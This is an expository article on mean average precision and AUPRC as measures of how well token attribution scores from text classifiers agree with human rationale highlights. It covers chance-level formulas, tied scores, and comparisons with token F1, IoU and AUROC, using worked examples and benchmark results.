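# Mean average precision as a measure of agreement between model attributions and human token annotations

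## How agreement between attributions and human highlights is scored

Mean average precision (MAP) is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers use to grade explanations of what a language-processing model did. These explanations score each word of a text by its contribution to the model's output. People who haven't seen the model mark the words they think justify the correct answer, and MAP is high when those words rank near the top by score. The measure comes from research on search engines, and researchers began using it to study model explanations around 2020. Computing MAP takes a few lines of code, but a high value is harder to interpret, partly because of small choices in the computation.

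### Attribution scores and highlights

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Here, each of the eight words is one token. If the correct label is positive, an annotator asked to mark the reason for that label might mark "acting is superb". The marked tokens form a highlight, which much of the literature calls a rationale. A gold highlight is one used as the reference for grading, and researchers often build it by merging the marks of several annotators, for instance by majority vote on each token. The highlight share is the fraction of the text's tokens that the highlight covers, which here is three of eight.

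The human highlights are compared with attribution scores for the model. An attribution method gives each input token a score meant to measure how much the token contributed to the output. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), sorts these methods into families. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. Integrated Gradients, a common variant, averages that slope along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a token and record how much the output changes. Shapley methods average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. Surrogate methods such as LIME run the model on many altered copies of the text, fit a simple model to its outputs, and take the scores from the simple model.

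Attribution methods can contradict one another about a single prediction. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with conflicting heat maps for one tweet. For a real model, there is normally no record of each token's true contribution to check the methods against, so researchers use human highlights as the reference when choosing among them. Highlights are fairly cheap to collect for text, whereas for images Atanasova and colleagues found only one suitable dataset, with 536 annotated boxes.

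A second reason to score agreement is to find problems in the model, more than in the attribution method. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) observe in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* that poor agreement with human annotations usually accompanies biased predictions or a failure to generalize. A low score may therefore mean that the model reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons.

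### Plausibility and faithfulness

Mean average precision (MAP) against human highlights measures the plausibility of an attribution. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For token scores, plausibility in practice means that the scores match what people take to be the reasons, and faithfulness means that they match what the model relied on. MAP doesn't measure faithfulness, because no step of the computation checks the scores against the model.

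A fake attribution method could ignore the model and score each word in the film review by looking it up in a list of emotive adjectives. It would rank "superb" first and agree fairly well with the annotator. Its agreement would be the same even if the model classified reviews by their length.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because it is persuasive. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of explanations or human-provided gold labels. Anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

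On this view, MAP cannot directly test faithfulness. It could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if there is reason, independent of MAP, to think that the model and the annotators rely on the same words.

### The calculation

Suppose an attribution method explains the positive label and gives the eight tokens the scores below. We first sort the tokens by score, from highest to lowest. Precision at a given rank is the share of tokens at or above that rank that are highlighted. Recall is the share of all highlighted tokens that are at or above that rank.

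| Rank | Token | Score | Highlighted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.62 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | but | 0.31 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | acting | 0.24 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | plot | 0.12 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | the | 0.08 | no | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| 6 | is | 0.05 | yes | 3/6 | 3/3 |
| 7 | The | 0.02 | no | 3/7 | 3/3 |
| 8 | drags | −0.40 | no | 3/8 | 3/3 |

The second step is to take the precision at each highlighted token and ignore the other rows. The highlighted tokens sit at ranks 1, 3 and 6, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/6. The mean of these values is the average precision (AP) of the text:

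AP = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

Software usually computes AP from a formula that looks different, and the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a standard Python library, gives it as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. If no two tokens share a score, each threshold adds one token, and n is simply the rank. Recall rises only when a highlighted token appears, each time by one over the size of the highlight. Ranks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 therefore contribute nothing, and the rest contribute (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), which is 0.72 again.

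The last step is to average over the N texts of a dataset:

MAP = (1/N) Σ APᵢ

If a second review had an AP of 0.40, the MAP of the two reviews would be 0.56. Every text has the same weight in this mean, regardless of its length.

AP depends only on the order of the attribution scores. Multiplying every score by a hundred leaves AP unchanged, which is convenient because gradients and Shapley values come on different scales. However, a token that scores slightly higher than the next one counts the same as a token that scores ten times higher. Changes in order affect AP most at the top of the ranking. Swapping "superb" and "but" at ranks 1 and 2 lowers AP from 0.72 to 0.56, while swapping "is" and "The" at ranks 6 and 7 lowers it only to 0.70.

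Many papers report the same comparison as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold on the scores, and the area under it summarizes the ranking. AP is one of several ways to compute that area. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and gives 0.68 for the film review. According to the scikit-learn documentation, this rule can be too optimistic. With eight distinct scores it cannot exceed AP, because precision never falls on reaching a highlighted token, but it can when many tokens share one score and a single line spans a wide stretch of recall. An older convention from search evaluation replaces each precision with the best precision at that recall or higher, then averages over eleven fixed recall levels, which gives 0.73. Two papers' AUPRC values may therefore differ slightly only because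 the area was computed differently.

### From search engines to explanations

Mean average precision (MAP) was originally used to score rankings of documents for a query, instead of rankings of tokens in a text. The Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a 2008 textbook, defines it the same way, with relevant documents in place of the film review's highlighted tokens. By then MAP was the most standard measure at TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations, and it had a reputation for being stable and for separating good systems from poor ones.

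AP behaves somewhat differently for attributions than for document search. A search engine may never return a relevant document, in which case that document counts as a precision of zero. An attribution method scores every token, so every highlighted token appears somewhere in the ranking and AP is always above zero. Even a random ordering gets a positive score, called the chance level, which is high for some texts.

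The textbook also notes that one search system's AP typically ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries, and that AP tends to vary more across queries for one system than across systems for one query. The set of queries must therefore be large and varied. If AP varies across texts in the same way, a MAP from a few dozen texts depends as much on the choice of texts as on the attribution method.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought the measure to model explanations in *ERASER*, a benchmark that put seven existing datasets with human highlights into one format. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles averaging 4,761. They proposed measures of overlap for methods that select a definite set of tokens, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for methods that give every token a score. They computed AUPRC by sweeping a threshold over the scores.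 They did not claim that these were the best measures, and they also published separate tests for faithfulness.

DeYoung and colleagues also pointed out that many human highlights are sufficient but not comprehensive, because the annotator marked enough text to justify the label and then stopped. In a long review that praises the acting in five places, the highlights may cover only two. An attribution method that ranks the other three passages first loses precision, even though those passages are good evidence for the label. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller highlights for parts of some test sets.

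Atanasova and colleagues were the ones to report the result as MAP, under the heading "agreement with human rationales". It is one of five properties on which they compared attribution methods; another is faithfulness, which they measure separately by masking the top-scored words and watching the model's performance drop. Their datasets differ greatly in how much the annotators marked:

| Dataset | Task | Mean tokens per text | Mean highlighted tokens |
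|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| Movie Reviews | sentiment of film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | sentiment of tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 |

Roughly a fifth of the tokens are highlighted in the first dataset, a fifteenth in the second and half in the third.

A classifier has a separate set of attribution scores for each possible label, and Atanasova and colleagues compute AP from the scores for the gold label, the one the dataset lists as correct. When the model answers wrongly, these scores describe evidence for an answer it did not give. Suppose the model had called the film review negative, and the attribution method's scores for the two labels were equal and opposite. The scores for "positive" would still give an AP of 0.72, but the scores for "negative", the label the model chose, would reverse the ranking and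 give 0.35. Using the gold label makes it easier to compare scores with highlights, since the annotators were justifying that label too. It also moves the test further from the model's behaviour, the drift that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

How to treat negative scores is a similar choice. "Drags" comes last in the table because it counts against the positive label. Some gradient methods report only the size of a contribution, not its sign. With such a method, "drags" would rise to second place and AP would be 0.64, even though the model and the highlight are the same.

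Atanasova and colleagues write that high agreement "does not necessarily mean that the saliency scores explain the predictions" (saliency score is their term for attribution score). They assume only that an explanation close to human reasoning will be easier for a user to follow, a hypothesis that computing MAP does not test.

Sarti and colleagues give an example of this caveat. A language model is given "A report about the Impressionists" and must continue with "has" or "have". "Report" is the grammatical reason for "has", so it is the only word highlighted. But the model may have learned that "A" nearly always introduces a singular noun, and may rely on that word instead, which is a reasonable way to get the verb right. A faithful attribution method would then rank "A" first and "report" second, for an AP of 1/2. A method that misrepresented the model by ranking "report" first would have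 an AP of 1.

### Measures that need a cut-off

The main alternatives to AP compare two sets of tokens, so somebody must first decide how many top-scored tokens to select. Let S be the selected tokens and H the highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, has the usual definitions:

- Token precision is the number of tokens in both S and H divided by the number in S. Token recall has the same numerator, divided by the number in H.
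- Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens in both S and H divided by the number in at least one of them.

Precision at k is token precision when S contains the k highest-scoring tokens. For the film review, it is 2/3 at k = 3 and 2/5 at k = 5.

Precision at k is easy to explain and suits a display that shows only a few words. But it averages badly across texts, because the number of highlighted tokens limits the score that even a perfect ranking can reach. The average e-SNLI text has 5.3 highlighted tokens, so no method could average more than 0.53 at k = 10. Setting k to the number of highlighted tokens in each text removes this ceiling. Search researchers call the resulting measure R-precision, and according to the Stanford NLP Group, it correlates closely with MAP in search.

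Researchers have settled the cut-off in quite different ways. Sarti and colleagues select the tokens whose score lies more than one standard deviation above the text's mean. For IoU, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, select as many tokens as the annotator marked. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, select every token at or above the text's median score, which amounts to about half the text however little the annotators marked. Applied to the one ranking of the film review, the three rules lead to three results:

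| Rule for selecting tokens | Tokens selected | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above mean plus one standard deviation (Sarti and colleagues) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| As many as the annotator marked (Tropeano and colleagues) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| At or above the median (Talukdar and colleagues) | 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The same name can refer to different measures. In ERASER, "IoU F1" is the F1 score computed from matched spans, where a selected span counts as a match if its IoU with a highlighted span exceeds 0.5. Talukdar and colleagues use "IOU-F1" for the plain IoU ratio. With the top three tokens selected, the film review scores 0 on the first definition and 0.50 on the second.

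Average precision (AP) doesn't require choosing a cut-off, because it takes every cut-off into account. Choosing one well requires a separate set of annotated texts for tuning, which small studies rarely have. Tropeano and colleagues had four annotators, who together marked 23 different texts per dataset. They say they avoided further measures that need a tuned cut-off because they had no validation set.

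AP is less realistic because it doesn't use a cut-off. Someone reading a heat map or highlighting text does stop somewhere, and AP doesn't measure whether an attribution method could have found the right place to stop. Sarti and colleagues therefore use F1 in their main analysis, since selecting tokens resembles what the annotators did. They describe F1 as a lower bound on plausibility and AUPRC as an upper bound. A better selection rule could raise F1. In their account, AUPRC shows how well the attribution scores would do with the best rule, which is seldom available in practice.

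The film review fits this description. F1 is 0.50 with their own rule and 0.67 at the best cut-off, while AP is 0.72. However, the upper bound does not hold in general. If the three highlighted tokens are at ranks 2, 3 and 4, AP is 0.64, but selecting the top four tokens gives an F1 of 0.86. The wrong token in first place lowers every precision value that AP averages, whereas F1 at a well-chosen cut-off counts it only once. "Upper bound" is best read as a remark about selection rules, and reporting an F1 higher than the AUPRC is not in itself a mistake.

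### The measure in recent research

Researchers still use AP in both forms, as MAP and as AUPRC. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compute MAP with the recall-weighted sum above and compare it with a random baseline. They also extend it to explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built AUPRC, token F1 and IoU F1 into *EvalxNLP*, a Python toolkit that runs eight attribution methods on a dataset and prints the three measures side by side, so users don't have to write any evaluation code.

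Tropeano and colleagues applied AUPRC to larger models, using it to score LIME and Kernel SHAP (a Shapley method) on five language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to 16 attention layers from the models to save computation and, keeping the attribution methods fixed, studied how the plausibility of the explanations changed as the models shrank.

*Disagreeing Rationales* uses a graded reference for AUPRC instead of a yes-or-no highlight. The reference records how far the annotators agreed on each token, and it is compared with the model's attention weights, the internal numbers the model uses to combine information from different tokens. Standard AP requires each token to be either in the highlight or out of it, so a merged gold highlight doesn't show whether three annotators marked a word or only two.

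Talukdar and colleagues use AUPRC to measure whether explanations are unfair to some groups. Their data come from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts with highlights for hateful or offensive content, and they take AUPRC as their primary measure because the highlights are sparse. They average the score over the posts that target each of eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people, and treat the largest gap between two groups as a measure of unfairness. Worse explanations for one group would produce such a gap, but so could annotators highlighting a larger share of the text in posts about another group, because the chance level of AUPRC rises with that share.

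## What arithmetic shows about chance, sparse highlights and ties

The chance level of average precision (AP) depends only on the length of a text and the number of highlighted tokens, so anyone with the highlights can calculate it before running a model. For the film review, with three of eight words highlighted, random orderings have an average AP of 0.53, which makes the attribution method's 0.72 look less impressive.

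### The chance level

Take a text of N tokens, m of them highlighted, and suppose that every ordering is equally likely. AP adds up the precision at each highlighted token and divides by m, so we can ask what each rank contributes on average. Rank i holds a highlighted token with probability m/N. When it does, the other m − 1 highlighted tokens are spread over the remaining N − 1 ranks, and each of the i − 1 ranks above holds one with probability (m − 1)/(N − 1). The expected precision at rank i is then

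(1/i) · [1 + (i − 1)(m − 1)/(N − 1)]

where the first 1 in the bracket is the token at rank i itself. Multiplying by m/N, summing over all ranks and dividing by m gives the chance level:

E[AP] = (1/N) · [N(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H_N (N − m)/(N − 1)]

H_N is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For the film review, H_8 is 2.72, and the formula gives (2.29 + 1.94)/8 = 0.53.

Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, prove a more general version for recommender systems, which reduces to the formula here when the cut-off k is the whole list. Resta (2012) had already given a closed expression in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*. The formula is easiest to check against an example that Bestgen (2015) worked out by hand in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. Five documents,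 two of them relevant, allow ten different orderings of relevant and irrelevant documents, and the mean AP over those orderings is 0.593, which matches the formula.

Bestgen's target was a common shortcut, which takes the chance level to be the share of relevant items (0.40 in that example). The shortcut is tempting because a random ranking spreads the highlighted tokens evenly, and the expected precision at any fixed rank really is m/N. But AP uses precision only at ranks where a highlighted token has just appeared, and that token counts towards its own precision. If it comes first, precision there is 1 however sparse the highlight. Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu (2004), in *Expected Average Precision*, write the sum of precisions as a sum over pairs of ranks, which makes the source of the excess visible: it comes from the pairs in which a token is matched with itself. Subtracting the highlight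 share from the chance level leaves

E[AP] − m/N = (1 − m/N) · (H_N − 1)/(N − 1)

Because H_N grows only as fast as a logarithm, the excess shrinks as texts get longer.

| Tokens in the text | Chance level, 20% highlighted | Chance level, 50% highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Bestgen found that the excess stays below 0.01 for 600 or more items, which follows from the last formula, so the shortcut is accurate enough for large collections. Chen, Ziai and colleagues (2022), in *Match Cutting*, rank pairs of film shots by how well they would cut together and use the share of good pairs as their baseline. They confirm this baseline to two decimals by simulation with 10,000 items, where the excess is under 0.001. For a tweet of 20 tokens, the excess is about 0.07 if half the tokens are highlighted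 and 0.11 if a fifth are.

The effect on a fairness audit like that of Talukdar and colleagues can be large. If annotators highlight 8 of 20 tokens in posts about one group and 4 of 20 in posts about another, random scores have a MAP of 0.48 on the first set and 0.31 on the second. This gap of 0.17 comes only from the difference in how many tokens are highlighted.

Some evaluations compute AP over only the top k items and divide by the smaller of k and m. The chance level of this variant does not rise or fall steadily with k. For a list of 50 items with 25 relevant, Manzhos and colleagues calculate a chance level of 0.36 for k = 5, 0.28 for k = 25 and 0.44 for k = 40. For the full list, it is 0.54. A truncated MAP therefore needs a baseline computed at the same cut-off.

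### Luck in small samples

A single random ranking can score far from the chance level. The three highlighted words of the film review can occupy the eight ranks in 56 ways, and nine of those give an AP of 0.72 or more. A random ordering therefore does at least as well as the attribution method about one time in six, so a single short text is almost no evidence that a method beats chance.

The variance formula of Manzhos and colleagues makes it possible to do this for longer texts without listing the orderings. It gives a standard deviation of 0.18 for the film review. For a text of 27 tokens with 5 highlighted, close to the average in e-SNLI, the chance level is 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.115. Averaging over n such texts divides the standard deviation by the square root of n:

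| Number of texts | Standard deviation of a random MAP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 |
| 23 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.012 |
| 9,824 | 0.001 |

The last row uses the size of the e-SNLI test set, and its value matches the ±0.001 spread Atanasova and colleagues report for their random rankings. The second row uses the number of texts per dataset that Tropeano and colleagues had annotated. If those texts resembled e-SNLI's, a MAP up to about 0.05 above the chance level could easily be luck.

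These figures can only be used to test whether a method does better than random ordering on a given set of texts, because the texts and highlights are fixed and only the ranking varies. A method's MAP also depends on which texts the researchers sampled, so the true uncertainty about it may be larger. To compare two methods, it is better to take the difference in AP on each text and look at how those differences vary, since a text that is easy for one method is often easy for the other.

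### Three datasets corrected for chance

The three datasets used by Atanasova and colleagues are a good test of the formula because they also scored random rankings. The average text and highlight lengths are enough for a first estimate.

| | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweet Sentiment Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight share | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Chance level from average lengths | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
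| MAP of the random rankings | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

The formula comes much closer than the highlight share on the two datasets of short texts, though it is slightly low on all three. Variation in text length is a likely reason. For texts of the same length, the chance level is linear in m, so the average m is enough. But as texts get longer, the chance level falls steeply and then flattens, so texts of mixed lengths have a higher average chance level than a text of average length. With five highlighted tokens each, a 10-token text has a chance level of 0.61 and a 40-token text 0.20, for a mean of 0.40, while a 25-token text has a chance level of 0.29. It is safer to apply the formula to each text and average the results, or to score random rankings as the study did.

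With a chance level in hand, a MAP can be put on a scale where 0 means no better than random and 1 means perfect agreement:

chance-corrected MAP = (MAP − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A negative value means the attribution method did worse than random. The study applied attribution methods to three kinds of classifier: BERT, a pre-trained transformer; a convolutional network (CNN); and an LSTM, which reads a text token by token. The table uses the best attribution method for each classifier and dataset, with the MAP of the random rankings as the chance level.

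| Classifier | e-SNLI, raw → corrected | Movie Reviews, raw → corrected | Tweets, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.624 → 0.47 | 0.193 → 0.12 | 0.774 → 0.47 |
| CNN | 0.600 → 0.43 | 0.125 → 0.05 | 0.816 → 0.57 |
| LSTM | 0.511 → 0.30 | 0.110 → 0.03 | 0.711 → 0.32 |

Before correcting for chance, agreement with people appears much better for tweets than for e-SNLI. The correction eliminates the difference of 0.15 for BERT and reduces the difference for the LSTM from 0.20 to 0.02. For these two models, nearly all of the apparent advantage arises because annotators marked about half of each tweet. For the CNN, a difference of 0.14 remains after the correction.

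Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, rescale AP in the same way but use the share of positive cases as the chance level, which is reasonable for the large samples they have in mind. Using highlight shares instead of random rankings as the baseline here would give BERT 0.53 for e-SNLI and 0.56 for tweets, and a small, spurious lead for tweets would reappear.

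Within one dataset, the correction subtracts the same number from every MAP and divides by the same number, so it cannot change the order of the attribution methods. It is useful for comparing datasets, or groups of texts within a dataset, but even then it depends on assumptions that may not hold.

One assumption behind the chance correction is that an uninformative attribution method orders tokens at random. Atanasova and colleagues also computed attributions on models with random weights. On e-SNLI, a plain gradient method had a MAP of 0.41 on the untrained LSTM, well above the 0.30 of random rankings, and 0.50 on the trained one. The trained LSTM's corrected value is 0.29 with random ordering as the baseline, but only 0.15 with the untrained LSTM as the baseline. On an untrained BERT, the same method had a MAP of 0.255, which is below random. Untrained networks evidently already order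 the tokens in a non-random way, which can place the highlighted tokens higher or lower than chance would.

Another assumption is that a perfect score is attainable. If two careful annotators would not reach an AP of 1 against each other, the realistic ceiling is below 1, and it may vary between datasets. How researchers merge annotations also matters, because keeping every token that any annotator marked gives a larger m than a majority vote does.

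The low values for movie reviews may have several causes. BERT reads at most 512 tokens and the average review has 835, so it never sees highlights near the end of a long review. This can't fully explain the low values, because the CNN and the LSTM have no such built-in limit and their values are even lower. Sparse highlights also lower the corrected score, as a comparison with another measure, AUROC, shows at the end of this section.

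### One highlighted token, all of them, or none

When a text has a single highlighted token, AP is 1 divided by that token's rank. Dropping from first place to second halves the score, while dropping from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. The chance level is H_N/N, where N is the number of tokens and H_N is the Nth harmonic number, and it can be high. "A report about the Impressionists", the example in which "report" is the only highlighted word, has five words and a chance level of 0.46. The faithful attribution that ranked "A" first and "report" second had an AP of 0.50, barely above chance.

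Longer highlights soften the effect of a single mistake. Imagine an attribution method that always gives its highest score to the full stop and otherwise ranks every highlighted token ahead of the rest. Its AP would be 1 − (H_{m+1} − 1)/m:

| Highlighted tokens | AP with one wrong token in first place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 56 | 0.94 |

The same habitual error would lower this method's score by 0.29 on a typical e-SNLI text, 0.20 on a typical tweet and 0.06 on a typical film review. MAP can therefore differ between datasets because of a single error that lowers scores more where highlights are short.

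At the other extreme, an annotator may highlight every token. Any ranking then has an AP of 1, so the text raises MAP but gives no information about the attributions. This could plausibly happen with the neutral tweets in Tweet Sentiment Extraction, since no particular word makes a tweet neutral and an annotator may mark all of it. Suppose a quarter of a dataset's texts are fully highlighted, and the others have a MAP of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.40. The MAP of the whole dataset is then 0.70.

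Chance correction handles this case well if it comes after averaging. The fully highlighted texts also raise the dataset's chance level, from 0.40 to 0.55, and the corrected value is 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. The other texts alone give 0.20/0.60, which is also 0.33, because adding the fully highlighted texts shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Correcting each text separately gives 0/0 for a fully highlighted text, which then has to be left out.

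The two procedures also differ for ordinary texts. If the 10-token and 40-token texts from before, with five highlighted tokens each, have APs of 0.80 and 0.40, correcting each text and then averaging gives 0.37, whereas averaging first gives 0.33. Correcting each text separately gives more weight to texts with a high chance level, because it divides by a smaller number for those texts.

AP is undefined for a text with no highlighted tokens, because its formula divides by zero. Such texts are normal in some datasets, such as hate speech collections, where harmless posts have nothing to mark. An evaluation script might skip these texts, count them as zero or stop with an error. If it counts them as zero and they make up a tenth of the dataset, a MAP of 0.60 on the other texts becomes 0.54 overall, which is not comparable with a baseline computed without them.

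Average highlight lengths don't show how often annotators marked none or all of a text. An average of 10 highlighted tokens in 20.5 could mean that annotators marked half of every tweet, or that they marked all of some tweets and almost nothing in others. The MAP of random rankings can't distinguish these cases either, because at a fixed text length it depends only on the average m. One line of code would be enough to count the empty and full highlights directly.

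### Tied scores

The calculations so far assume that every token has its own rank, but attribution methods can give several tokens the same score. A surrogate model may use only a few words and give the rest a weight of exactly zero. A score computed for a whole word may be copied to each of its pieces. Tokens beyond a model's length limit may have no score, and an evaluation script may fill in zeros.

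Suppose an attribution method gives "superb" a score of 0.62 and the other seven words of the film review a score of zero. "Superb" ranks first. The other highlighted words, "acting" and "is", are in a seven-way tie, and AP depends on how the software handles that tie.

| Treatment of the tie | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the tied words in text order | 0.55 |
| Keep them in reverse text order | 1.00 |
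| Average over all orders of the tied words | 0.72 |
| Add the tied words as one group, step-wise | 0.58 |
| Add them as one group, with a straight line between points | 0.79 |

The attribution scores are identical in every row. The first two rows show what can happen when a program uses whatever order its sort returns. Both highlighted words are near the end of the sentence, so text order puts them last and reverse order puts them at the top. A program can easily produce the reverse order by sorting from low to high and then flipping the list.

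Grouping tied items avoids this arbitrariness and makes the score reproducible. Su and colleagues let all items with the same score enter together, take the precision after the whole group has entered, and weight it by the group's share of the positive cases. For the review, a third of the highlighted words enter with precision 1 and two thirds with precision 3/8, so AP is 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/8 = 0.58. The scikit-learn formula in the previous section gives the same result because it treats each distinct score as one threshold. The grouped score is lower than the average over all orders because each tied word gets the precision at the group's last position.

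The last row uses the trapezoidal rule, which here draws a single straight line from the point where "superb" enters, with recall 1/3 and precision 1, to the end of the tie, with recall 1 and precision 3/8. Halfway along, at a recall of 2/3, the line has a precision of 0.69. But reaching that recall would mean including about half the tied words, among them one of the two highlighted ones, and precision would then be about 2/4.5, or 0.44. The real curve lies below the line, so the trapezoidal rule overestimates the area under it.

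Ties are most extreme in a blank explanation, where the attribution method gives every token a score of zero. Step-wise AP then equals the highlight share, which is 0.375 for the film review. This is below the chance level of 0.53, so the chance-corrected score would be negative. The trapezoidal rule, with its usual starting point at recall 0 and precision 1, gives the blank explanation 0.69. That is slightly higher than the 0.68 it gives the original scores, a fairly good explanation that ranked all eight words and put "superb" first. The distortion is much greater on sparse highlights. With 7% of tokens highlighted, the blank explanation has a trapezoidal AUPRC of about 0.53, against a chance level near 0.07.

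Of these treatments, averaging over the orders of the tied tokens fits the chance-level formula best. If all tokens are tied, the average is exactly the chance level, as it should be for an explanation with no information. Averaging over several random shuffles of the tokens before sorting comes close enough in practice. When an attribution method produces many zeros, a reported AUPRC is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how ties were handled and how the area was computed.

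### AUROC as an alternative

A measure with a fixed chance level would avoid much of this trouble. The obvious candidate is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted token has a higher score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with a tie counting as half. The film review has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one highlighted and one unhighlighted token. The highlighted token scores higher in 11 of them, so AUROC is 0.73.

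Random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5 for any text length and any highlight share, as long as the text has at least one highlighted and one unhighlighted token. A blank explanation has exactly 0.5, and there is no dispute about how to break ties. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) reports AUROC for several attribution methods on a sentiment classifier. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across the model's layers, had an AUROC of 0.28. Because chance is always 0.5, this score shows that the method tended to rank the highlighted tokens below the others. An AP for the same method would mean little without a separately computed chance level.

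AUROC can be high on sparse highlights even when the top of the ranking is useless, so Ferreira and colleagues report AP beside it. Suppose two attribution methods rank the tokens in a film review of average length, which has 835 tokens, 56 of them highlighted. The first method ranks 78 unhighlighted tokens first, then all 56 highlighted tokens, then the rest. Its AUROC is 0.90 because the highlighted tokens still outrank 90% of the unhighlighted ones, but none of its 50 top-ranked tokens is highlighted. The second method ranks 50 of the highlighted tokens first and the other six last. Its AUROC is 0.89, but its AP is 0.90, compared with 0.25 for the first method.

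Su and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of a ranking, in which precision starts at one level and later drops to a lower one. A ranking can reach a given AUROC with high initial precision that soon drops or with mediocre precision that lasts. When AP and AUROC are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1, AP in this model is roughly AUROC times the initial precision. Simulations with 500 items suggest that this is also a good approximation for more realistic rankings.

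They also show how sparsity affects real measurements, using blood markers from 83 patients with late-stage prostate cancer and 82 healthy people. To imitate a rarer disease, they copied each healthy person's record 10 times and then 100 times. For one marker, AUROC stayed near 0.86 while AP fell from 0.80 to 0.37 and then to 0.06. Another marker had an AUROC of 0.78 after the copying but kept an AP of 0.57, because its highest values belonged mostly to patients. Despite its lower AUROC, the second marker is far more useful for screening a large population, where doctors can follow up only a few alarms.

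The same experiment shows a limit of chance correction. As healthy people are added, the chance level falls, but not enough to offset the fall in AP. The first marker's corrected AP drops from about 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0.05, although the marker separates patients from healthy people as well as before. Correction removes the part of AP that a random ranking would get, but it is still harder to rank a few positives ahead of many negatives.

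Some of the gap between BERT's corrected values on movie reviews (0.12) and e-SNLI (0.47) would appear even if the attributions separated highlighted from unhighlighted words equally well on both, because a fifteenth of the tokens are highlighted in movie reviews and a fifth in e-SNLI. The gap therefore does not establish that the attributions separate the words less well on movie reviews. Similarly, the corrected values for e-SNLI and tweets are equal, but the shares of highlighted tokens are 0.19 and 0.49, so the e-SNLI attributions could have the higher AUROC.

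AUROC is the safer choice for asking whether attributions agree with people more on one dataset than on another, because the highlight share does not affect it directly. AP is more useful for choosing a method to show users a handful of important words in a long document, because it is closer to what they will see and its chance level is the same for all methods on one dataset. The two measures can rank methods differently. In a breast cancer screening trial with over 42,000 women and 335 cancers, Su and colleagues found a higher AUROC for digital mammography (0.753 against 0.735) but a higher AP for film (0.166 against 0.144). The differences are small, and the researchers lacked the paired data needed to test them. But highlights in long documents are sparse, as cancers were in the trial, so a ranking of attribution methods there could also depend on the measure.

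## Benchmark studies that rank attribution methods by agreement

Researchers usually report mean average precision (MAP) in benchmark studies. They train a classifier, run several attribution methods on it, and rank the methods by their agreement with human highlights. Atanasova and colleagues established this design in 2020 and found that gradient methods agreed most with the highlights. Some later studies found the opposite. Much of the conflict seems to come from the apparently minor step of reducing a method's raw output, often hundreds of numbers per token, to one score per token.

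### Six methods on three classifiers

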